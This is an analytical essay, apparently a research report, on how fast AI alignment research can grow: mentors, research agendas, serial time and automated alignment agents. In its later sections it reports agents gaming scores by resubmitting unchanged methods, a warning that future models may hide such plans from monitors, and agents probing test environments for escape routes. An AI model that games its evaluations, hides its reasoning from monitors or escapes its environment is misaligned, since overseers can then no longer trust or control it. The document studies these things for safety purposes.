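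The field is not very good at attracting senior professionals from outside. University groups reach large numbers of students cheaply, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found nothing comparable for senior professionals. A few organisations offer them career advice or events, but these professionals still need a way to gain experience and credibility. In the model, recruiting ten outsiders a year for every 100 mentors increases growth slightly more than halving the training time does.

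Kidd points out in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying that newcomers would dilute their quality. The comparison is a little unfair, because those companies pay very well and can hire engineers whom other firms have already trained. But their growth shows that an organisation can expand much faster than its own staff can train apprentices, as long as it can hire experienced people from elsewhere.

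The shortage of supervisors is therefore real, but it doesn't fix how fast the field can grow. More funding could probably speed up growth in experimental work on established agendas by paying for research managers and experienced outsiders. It would do less to increase the number of people who can judge which agendas are worth pursuing, because that judgment takes years to develop and it is hard to tell in advance who will have it.

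### Operations staff and founders

Researchers also need people to run payroll, recruitment and offices. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, but that programme managers need some knowledge of it. Experienced heads of operations seem to be especially scarce, and a good one might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. The evidence for this is thin and includes five unpublished interviews.

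Kidd said MATS hired only 2% to 3% of its recent applicants for operations jobs, though he saw no shortage of qualified ones. He thought growing organisations had the most trouble finding Amplifiers, who can read research papers and work with engineers as well as manage people. Status may be part of the problem. Kidd and Haimes had both heard of operations staff who told people at AI safety offices what they did and saw them look disappointed.

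New organisations could create jobs for some of the juniors whom existing ones cannot take on. Kidd argues that the field has undervalued founders and that it needed training programmes and incubators sooner than it got them. A reply to *AI safety undervalues founders* warns against encouraging juniors in particular to start organisations, because founders constantly have to judge what is best without a mentor and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong.

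It is unclear whether there is a shortage of founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data and guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, of which perhaps only a few achieve much. MATS says that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded start-ups that are still active, including Apollo Research. According to Kidd, a nonprofit founder needs references from well-known researchers to get funding, so new organisations also depend on the people with the least time to spare. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme.

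## Is the field short of ideas worth working on?

Critics have argued for years that few alignment research agendas address the hard part of the problem, by which they usually mean keeping control of AI systems that are more capable than the people who check their work. If they are right, the field would gain little from more people, even with enough money and mentors. Others reply that researchers have far too few staff to run all the useful experiments they have in mind. Both could be true, since an experiment can be useful without addressing the hard part.

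### The charge that most research avoids the hard part

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complained that far fewer people worked on alignment than outsiders thought, and that hardly any of them were tackling its core problem. He counted about 300 alignment researchers, against at least 100,000 people in machine learning. He thought the core problem was supervision. Current methods rely on people to judge what a model does, but nobody could check the code if a model designed its own successor in hundreds of thousands of lines. Asking the model whether the design is safe would help only if it answered honestly.

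Aschenbrenner considered the main research agendas of the time and thought all of them were inadequate. He doubted mathematical proofs about neural networks would work, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments. He thought interpretability was worth having but probably too slow, and he expected training on human ratings to fail once people could no longer rate the answers. The companies planned to let each generation of models help supervise the next and to improvise from there. He thought this was the most plausible plan, and found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better.

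He was still optimistic. He saw alignment as a machine-learning problem that excellent researchers had barely tried to solve, and he wanted billion-dollar projects to recruit them. On this view, good agendas are scarce because too few such researchers have looked for them, so recruiting more would produce more ideas.

Most of the replies disputed his optimism but did not address the charge. One reader argued that no AI can be aligned with humanity, because people, companies and states want incompatible things. Another answered that a system aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would be good enough. The first reader's objection has little force against Aschenbrenner, who only wanted AI systems to reliably do what their operators tell them.

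His survey is more than three years old, and the field has grown a good deal since, so the complaint about numbers is somewhat weaker now, though the complaint about content could still hold.

Wentworth (2024) had hoped that the field would settle on shared methods and then speed up, but by the end of 2024 he had given up that hope. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he wrote that most researchers work where progress is easiest, like the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

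His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob finish the same short training programme. Alice spends some months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the evidence people would check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Alice learns why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

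Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. If 10% of those on hard problems and 60% of those on easy ones are still working on them two years later, that leaves five people on hard problems and 30 on easy ones. Doubling the intake would double both numbers. So selection alone makes the average newcomer less valuable, but newcomers still add to the number of people working on hard problems.

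Wentworth's stronger conclusion depends on a claim about ability. He thinks most newcomers glimpse the hard problem, see no way to approach it, switch to something easier, and then find a reason why the easier work is valuable. In his experience, physicists do better because they know enough applied mathematics to borrow tools from a similar problem. He thinks the work requires roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and blames recruitment through student clubs for bringing in people below that level. If he is right, doubling the usual intake would add almost nobody who can work on the hard problem.

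He also suspects that company leaders pick whichever theory of AI risk lets them keep building. Companies employ a large share of the field, so such a bias could affect a lot of research.

Wentworth explains why researchers might choose easy problems. He says he takes it as given that they do, and links to earlier essays for the argument. He also allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

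### What other researchers replied

Leo Gao, who later signed the 2026 letter on pacing, agreed in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* that most everyday alignment work was streetlighting, but denied that this meant the whole field had gone astray. He compared Wentworth to older language researchers who insisted that neural networks captured only the surface of language and so made no progress towards intelligence. Some of the papers that mattered most in hindsight, including an early one on how models improve with size, went almost unnoticed at first.

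Wentworth answered that every field produces plenty of bad work, but that in alignment the bad work also attracts the most followers. He judged research by whether it would still be useful once people had solved the rest of the problem and much else had changed. He thought interpretability could pass this test. He wrote that it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems, given about ten times as much time as he expected to have.

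This is a large concession, because a field with a promising direction but too little time to pursue it would benefit from a delay. But the delay would have to be long. If Wentworth expected five more years, he was asking for fifty, so an extra year or two would be far too little.

Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about what the hard part is. The lists of core problems that Wentworth linked to all differ, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, published 27 points on which he disagreed with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. A researcher who sticks with a hard problem may therefore spend years on the wrong one. The commenter guessed that this had set the field back about as much as streetlighting had. This objection is the most damaging reply to Wentworth, because nobody can count the good agendas without an agreed way to recognise one.

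Estimates of how much alignment work is useful differ widely. One critic suspected that over 90% of the money for preventing an AI catastrophe went to people who did not seriously claim that their research would help prevent one, but admitted having no source for the figure. Someone with friends at Redwood Research, METR and Christiano's Alignment Research Center thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that seemed useful for the big problem. Both figures were impressions, and the two commenters may have had different people in mind, since the second expected the work of researchers they didn't know to be worse.

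Wentworth's account of recruitment held up poorly against readers' replies. Someone from MATS replied that only about 20% of the fellows in its last four programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants. These figures make poor recruitment a less likely cause of streetlighting, though they don't refute the charge itself, because an experienced engineer can also choose an easy problem. Another reader asked whether anyone had put physicists to work on the core problems and checked the results. Wentworth's evidence was mainly his own experience, including his impression of the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

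One commenter made the reverse charge, calling the theoretical work a castle in the clouds. In this account, alignment research became grounded in reality only when people began to experiment on actual models, and the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to do so. The older theory relied on analogies with evolution and sometimes assumed unlimited computing power. A defender of theory replied that every technical discipline uses such idealisations, and that the experimenters had no better way to predict what a superintelligent system would do.

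Another reader quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued in 2017 that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. If alignment follows this pattern, good ideas will come out of experiments, and a shortage of people to run experiments will also cause a shortage of ideas.

The argument remains unsettled. In reviews written a year later, one reader gave Wentworth's post minus four points and said much of the work he dismissed was a sensible effort on tractable problems. Another gave it plus four, mostly for its descriptions of streetlighting and of people turning away from hard problems.

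### Experiments waiting for staff

New researchers have plenty to work on. Employers told MATS that they had long backlogs of experiments. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes pointed to seven open projects of his own and a list of 200 in interpretability.

Some of the agendas with few people working on them address the problem Aschenbrenner complained about. The *Shallow Review* estimated that weak-to-strong generalisation, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones, had at most 20 full-time equivalents. If it can use the 100 people that MATS's interviewers thought possible for a single agenda, it has room for at least five times its current staff.

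A lack of ideas therefore probably doesn't explain why headcount grows slowly. It could still hold back progress on the hard part, where the field needs both people who can carry out existing agendas and people who can start new ones, though few employers ask for the latter.

Short grants may make good ideas look scarcer than they are. A newcomer with six months of funding needs something to show by the end, so Bob's choice is safer than Alice's. One junior researcher wrote under Wentworth's post that short grants had kept them producing papers for longer than they thought right. Another had tried the hard version of the problem several times, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Someone from MATS wanted grants that would let some fellows explore for a year or two without reapplying.

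Funders have reason to be cautious. If good theoretical work can go years without visible results, grantmakers cannot easily tell it from work that will never produce any, and few have time to follow a subject closely enough to judge. Donors could fund longer attempts anyway and accept that most will fail. They could also ask researchers to publish their failures, which would take little effort and save others from repeating them.

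Morale also affects how many research agendas people pursue. One theorist partly blamed the neglect of theory on MIRI, which had pioneered it and then all but declared defeat, leading many people to conclude that any similar approach was doomed. In that case, researchers abandoned the agenda before exhausting it, and a field that looks short of directions may have some old ones worth trying again.

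### Do ideas get harder to find?

Alignment has no measure of progress that would show whether each researcher achieves less than before. Economists have looked for such a decline in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher's productivity must have fallen. The clearest case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. The economists found that research productivity had fallen in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the study alongside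 other research that reaches similar conclusions.

Research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5% a year, according to a passage from the paper that David Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. If alignment research became harder at the same rate while its workforce grew by 20% to 30% a year, its total output would still grow by 14% to 23% a year.

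There is little reason to expect the same rate, however. Bloom and colleagues' result depends on counting constant percentage growth as constant progress, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark. Each doubling of a chip's density adds as many transistors as the chip already had, so researchers who appear less and less productive in percentage terms have added more and more transistors. Nobody has an equivalent measure of progress in alignment, in percentages or otherwise.

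Chip designers also spent decades improving a product along a known path. Alignment has about a thousand researchers, most of whom arrived within the last few years, and may still have many easy discoveries to make. If better models make each experiment more informative, as Amodei believes, productivity could be rising. The general tendency to solve easier problems first does apply to alignment, and should eventually slow progress on any one agenda.

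### Do larger fields get stuck?

A growing field may also become worse at noticing new ideas. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, across 241 subjects. For each subject and year, it compared the number of new papers with how scientists cited them.

In the largest fields, the same papers tend to remain the most cited from year to year. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000. New papers in these fields are also less likely to be disruptive. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on.

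| Papers a year in the field | Share of papers that are disruptive | Share that reach the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

These are estimates from curves fitted to all the subjects. Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge each new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors stay close to what everyone already knows. New ideas also arrive so fast that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

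Field size may not be the real cause. Chu and Evans found that it mattered even after they controlled for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other explanations. In their *Supplementary Information*, they consider whether small, new fields explore until they agree on a fruitful set of ideas, which then helps them grow. If so, a stable list of famous papers would be a sign of success. Molecular biology has had the same most-cited paper since 1982, and Chu and Evans accept that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant.

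For alignment, the relevant measure of size is the number of papers, which has grown much faster than the number of people. Narrow counts for 2025 range from 744 papers at three conferences to 3,813 preprints. On the fitted curve, between about half and a little over a third of papers in a field of that size are disruptive, so alignment is near the favourable end. But if the number of preprints keeps growing by 82% a year, there will be more than 10,000 in 2027. A long delay could produce so many papers that good new ideas get lost, even with only a few thousand researchers in the field.

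This extrapolation is rough because the 241 subjects are mostly whole disciplines or large parts of them, and Chu and Evans could not study smaller specialities. Alignment researchers in a narrow agenda can still read nearly everything that matters to them, and many exchange ideas on forums. But their conference papers go to reviewers from across artificial intelligence, which has been one of the ten largest subjects in the data, so alignment could already have some of the problems of a large field.

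Chu and Evans suggest that institutions should reward researchers for writing fewer, deeper papers, and that leading journals should reserve space for unfamiliar work. Alignment funders could easily adopt the first idea, since a few of them provide most of the money.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

Some research needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. Byrnes used this to argue against leaving most safety work until powerful AI has almost arrived. Researchers would know more about the systems by then, but they would be in a hurry, and hiring ten times as many people rarely makes work go ten times faster. New concepts can take years to work out, and more years to win agreement. Engineers must build and test tools before others can use them, and recruits need training. A team that finds a fault in its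 system may have to start again with a different design.

On conceptual research, Byrnes refers his readers to Nate Soares of MIRI. A toy model from that discussion supposes that alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years, and nobody can shorten a chain by joining it. If *W* is the total work, *N* the number of researchers and *S* the length of the longest chain, the time to finish is at least

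*T* = max(*W*/*N*, *S*)

Twenty researchers would need 50 years and 40 would need 25. Adding more people wouldn't shorten that, so a field of 1,000 would also take 25 years. In the model, everyone does useful work. But even if only a tenth of the 1,000 did, and only half the time, they would finish the parallel part in about 20 years, before the chains were complete.

Suppose dangerous AI is 24 years away. An extra year would let the field finish, but another thousand researchers would not help. If dangerous AI is ten years away, neither would be enough, though the extra year would still advance each chain by a year. So a field that cannot use more people can still benefit from a delay.

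The same model shows the drawback of speeding up AI to have better systems to study. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves the chains unfinished, even if the better systems let researchers finish all the parallel work.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how long the real chains are. Watching how models behave is probably easy to divide among many people. Theory is harder to divide, because a new concept may only occur to someone who has absorbed the previous one and seen where it fails. The evidence for this comes largely from the history of science. Einstein, for example, is said to have needed about ten years to get from a first inkling to a theory. But a reader of Wentworth's post added that Einstein also sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and had help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Help from colleagues may therefore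 shorten a chain, even if its steps can't be divided among them.

Extra time helps a field much less when it has no promising direction. Without a first step to build on, researchers may have nothing to show for an added year. More people could search more widely, but they will find nothing if the problem has no solution. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a reply to his later report, takes a less absolute view. It holds that technical alignment work will probably not succeed in the time available, so nobody should base their plans on it, but that some people should continue because a series of breakthroughs remains possible.

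Few critics seem to think the field has no direction. Wentworth makes an exception for interpretability. Another severe critic in the same debate believed that the field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems, but very slowly, by starting with the easy ones and working outwards. Someone who holds that view should value extra years highly, though one or two might make little difference.

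Some chains also depend on AI development, because researchers have to wait for models they can test an idea on. One of Byrnes's readers thought that if machine learning had made no progress for 50 years from 2007, alignment research would eventually have stopped advancing too, but that the field was still very far from running out of things to learn from existing models.

It is unclear whether the field, with a thousand researchers, is already too large for more people to speed up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, examines the same limit in AI capabilities research. Two teams that write the same paper achieve hardly more than one, so additional researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's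 productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, nevertheless thinks that a lack of researchers and resources has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing the work. If this is true of alignment, a field of a thousand could still grow a great deal before serial steps became the main limit. He says hardly anyone has studied how far research can be divided, and suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents to see when they begin to duplicate each other's work.

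## Does headcount still measure capacity when AI systems do research?

By late 2026, AI agents could propose and test fixes for some alignment problems for a few dollars an hour, so the number of human researchers no longer shows how many experiments the field can run. The agents were much worse at open questions, which require deciding what to study and when to give up on an approach. Headcount is still a fair guide to how much of that judgement the field has.

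### Agents that fix measurable failures

In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton described in *A3* an agent that reduced political bias, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and similar faults with very little human help. A month later, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their agents outperformed human researchers in an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, one of the agendas with very few researchers. The team wanted to automate such work because they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Anthropic announced the result in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) and asked whether AI could speed up alignment research as it was already speeding up the development of new models.

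The most detailed test followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults for which public benchmarks exist: sycophancy, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealed uncertainty, jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, the experiment ran as follows:

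1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey, and each proposed a training method.
3. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a monitoring model checked the code.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a forum that all five agents could read.

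The agents then returned to the second step, repeating the cycle until the scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. The monitor rejected any method that copied the behaviour of a stronger model or used benchmark data. The scoring program disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

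closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting one test. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero instead of the 60% an ordinary average would give.

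The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten faults. The participants had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way as the agents' methods.

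The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On deception, the agents' winning methods closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one, according to Anthropic.

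Anthropic presents the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a way of working in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw its score, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so some of its lead will be luck. Researchers at the leading companies might have done better than the participants. A fairer test would let people revise their methods against the same scores.

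The difference in cost is hard to dispute. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the participants were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, although neither figure includes the GPUs.

In another trial, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same human-written literature, so Chen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The agents probably still need the field's earlier work. In a single run on sycophancy without the literature survey, they closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

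The agents also stayed close to that work. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which extends a published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the winning method did much better in an independent audit of power seeking but worse in an audit of sycophancy. More agents like these would test many variations but might add few new research directions.

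The last experiment was closer to what companies would want from such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit, so the score is weak evidence about faults outside the ten.

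### The same model on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that had no score to improve. Each came from a different paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but was not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it expects. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for calls to the model, a GPU budget and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

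The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments. They also wrote complete papers, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But the human authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

When their first ideas ran into trouble, the agents dropped ambitious hypotheses after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and settled for negative results that the evidence could not support. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers that the agents consulted kept finding serious faults in the drafts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and never started over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

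Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and showed most of the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a very small sample, and only the one on personas is close to alignment. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also say they are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. But the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The study is good evidence that Chen and colleagues' results did not yet extend to open questions. It can't show how long that will last, since Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

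OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention may be a brief correction, so the agents could still have done most of the work.

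By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. The ratio measures how long agents ran, and a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day spent solving a problem, so it can't establish that capacity was four times headcount. The figure also covers all of OpenAI's research, most of which is presumably not on alignment.

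### Measurable work goes first

These results fit a distinction Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He expects agents to take over empirical research (designing and running experiments towards a given goal) before conceptual research (working out what the goal should be). Agents can use a score to learn whether a training method works, but they have no comparable signal for whether a new way of thinking about alignment is progress. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, although researchers now usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part.

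Chen and colleagues similarly narrowed their claim. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized". An agent cannot optimise against a fault that nobody has noticed, or one so rare that no benchmark exists for it. People who can find such faults and build good tests for them therefore become more valuable as agents get cheaper.

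Theory may be an exception. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who co-founded the research nonprofit Resolution, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that theoretical work might be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. Automating it would help with the long chains of work that extra people cannot shorten. But a valid proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so someone still has to judge whether those assumptions describe real AI systems.

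### Checking and computing power

If agents produce results faster than people can check them, the number of competent checkers limits how many of those results the field can safely use. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. One person spending an hour on each would need about 40 weeks to check them all. Because benchmarks scored the methods, people had to look closely only at the winners. Without a trustworthy score, someone would have to read much more of the work to find the good parts.

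Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice. Developers would know if the agents found no solution, but an undetected mistake could leave them confident in a new model that is in fact misaligned, in which case the extra research output would do harm.

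AI systems can do part of the checking. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study correctly rejected the drafts, but all the drafts were bad, so the reviewers may have rejected good papers too. Until someone tests such reviewers on both good and bad alignment research, senior researchers, whom the field already lacks, will have to make the final judgement.

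Computing power is the other likely constraint. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. The lower figure equals the nonprofit salary assumed earlier when comparing funding with headcount. For a field of 1,000 researchers, the higher rate would cost $1.75 billion a year, about as much as the main funders expected to give to all of AI safety in 2026. Companies can presumably run their own models for less than they charge others. Funding that looked plentiful when it only had to cover salaries could become scarce again, especially outside the companies.

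Experiments will also need more computing power. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one GPU. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and a researcher may need many such runs to see one. The team worries that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Capabilities researchers also have the same agents. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #193*, that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The share of computing power that goes to alignment may soon be a better measure of capacity than the ratio of safety staff to other staff.

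### Seniors gain more than juniors

In the interviews MATS held in late 2025, organisations reported that AI tools helped senior engineers far more than juniors. Experienced engineers noticed when an agent had designed its code badly and told it what to change. Juniors often accepted the code, and someone later had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

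The tools have improved since, but these reports suggest that a senior researcher with a budget for agents may now contribute more than several newcomers, even though a headcount counts each person equally. The effect on training is more troubling, because juniors have traditionally learned to judge research by running experiments for someone more experienced. An employer that gives those experiments to agents gets results sooner, but trains fewer people who could check the agents' work a few years later. Fellowships could respond by having newcomers look for mistakes in agents' research, which would prepare them for the jobs that remain.

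### Halting training or halting use

Once AI systems do a good part of the research, the value of a delay depends on what stops. If companies stop training new models but keep running the existing ones, alignment researchers still have all their AI labour. Irving told Reed that if training stopped for ten years, people would still be learning to use current models better. He was talking about the economy, but this probably applies to research too, where agents often fail because they manage their time and budgets badly. He also suggested using a pause of a few months to shift resources from capabilities to safety.

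OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 was partly of this kind. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while some other research continued.

A second pause, in September, went further by stopping both the training and the internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models. Both resumed on 1 October, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI's alignment researchers presumably had to work without those models for the 11 days before that. Some AI labour continued, however. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* described how OpenAI set teams of agents to search its research environments for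 ways to escape, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws.

A company may have good reason to halt use as well as training, because a model that can break out of its test environment is dangerous whatever it is working on. The amount of research lost depends on how much weaker the remaining models are. Sonnet 5 nearly matched Anthropic's own alignment training on the ten faults, but it was only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning. Researchers who had to use models several generations older would lose much more.

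The effect on alignment research would also depend on the details of the rule. A ban on all training would have stopped Chen and colleagues' experiments, which trained small models hundreds of times, while a ban only on training models above a certain size would have allowed them. Lifland's model includes a waiting period during which companies can't use a new AI system to improve later ones. This could also block alignment work, since aligning a successor could count as improving it. An exemption for alignment would solve this, but companies might then describe ordinary product work as alignment.

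A halt also doesn't automatically free computing power for safety. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. If a pause is meant to speed up alignment research, the company or the regulator would have to reserve some of the idle GPUs for that research.

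A halt to training also keeps the agents roughly as capable as they were when it began. Better software and instructions might make them more useful, but Kirgis and colleagues had little success when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve their agents' set-up. If training had stopped in late 2026, people would probably have had to keep choosing the problems and judging the answers until it resumed.

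## What would one extra year of alignment research add?

An extra year would add about a fifth to all the technical safety research done so far. Under a simple model for problems of unknown difficulty, that would raise the chance of solving alignment in time by about three percentage points. The estimate of a fifth follows from the field's headcount and its growth. The three-point estimate also depends on how much work alignment needs, which nobody knows, so the calculation is mainly useful for seeing which assumptions matter.

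### People, rate of work and time

With *N* for the number of researchers, *w* for the amount each gets done in a year and *t* for the years left before highly capable AI arrives,

effort = *N* × *w* × *t*

Raising any one factor in research effort, such as time or the number of people, by 10% raises effort by 10%. More time and more people are therefore interchangeable, except for steps that researchers can only take one after another.

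Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez based their post *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022) on this arithmetic. They urged many alignment researchers to work on delaying AI instead. They thought that about 20% of the field was already doing so and recommended 40% to 60%. Their examples included tests that might persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, experiments that make theoretical risks concrete, and meetings with staff at AI companies.

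A reader called Emrik put the argument into symbols. If an average researcher adds *w* per year, working for the *n* years that remain adds *w* × *n*. Delaying AI by *m* years gives all *N* researchers in the field that much more time, which adds *N* × *w* × *m*. The delay adds more if *N* × *m* is greater than *n*. In a field of 600 people with ten years left, a person who could delay AI by more than six days would add more that way than by doing ten years of average research.

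Another reader, Linch, commented on Wasil's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing capabilities. On those numbers, one person can help alignment research about 100 times as much as they can slow capabilities, so they should prefer buying time only if they are about 100 times better at it than at research.

Emrik answered that the number of opponents cancels out, because they reduce the chance of success whichever job you choose. In a field of 300 researchers, an average one does about 0.3% of the work, so a year spent buying time matches a year of research if it gains 0.3% of a year, or about a day. Linch disagreed, arguing that AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, but a delay goes against their interests, and the more people have a stake in AI, the harder it is to persuade them to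 wait. Emrik called these fair points and later became less optimistic about buying time.

Linch's objection to the post is a good one, but it concerns how hard it is to get a delay. What alignment researchers do with a delay doesn't depend on how many people work on capabilities.

Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, and they planned to revise the figure. If 300 researchers share the benefit and we ignore the quality adjustment, each hour of work would add 18 seconds to one minute of delay.

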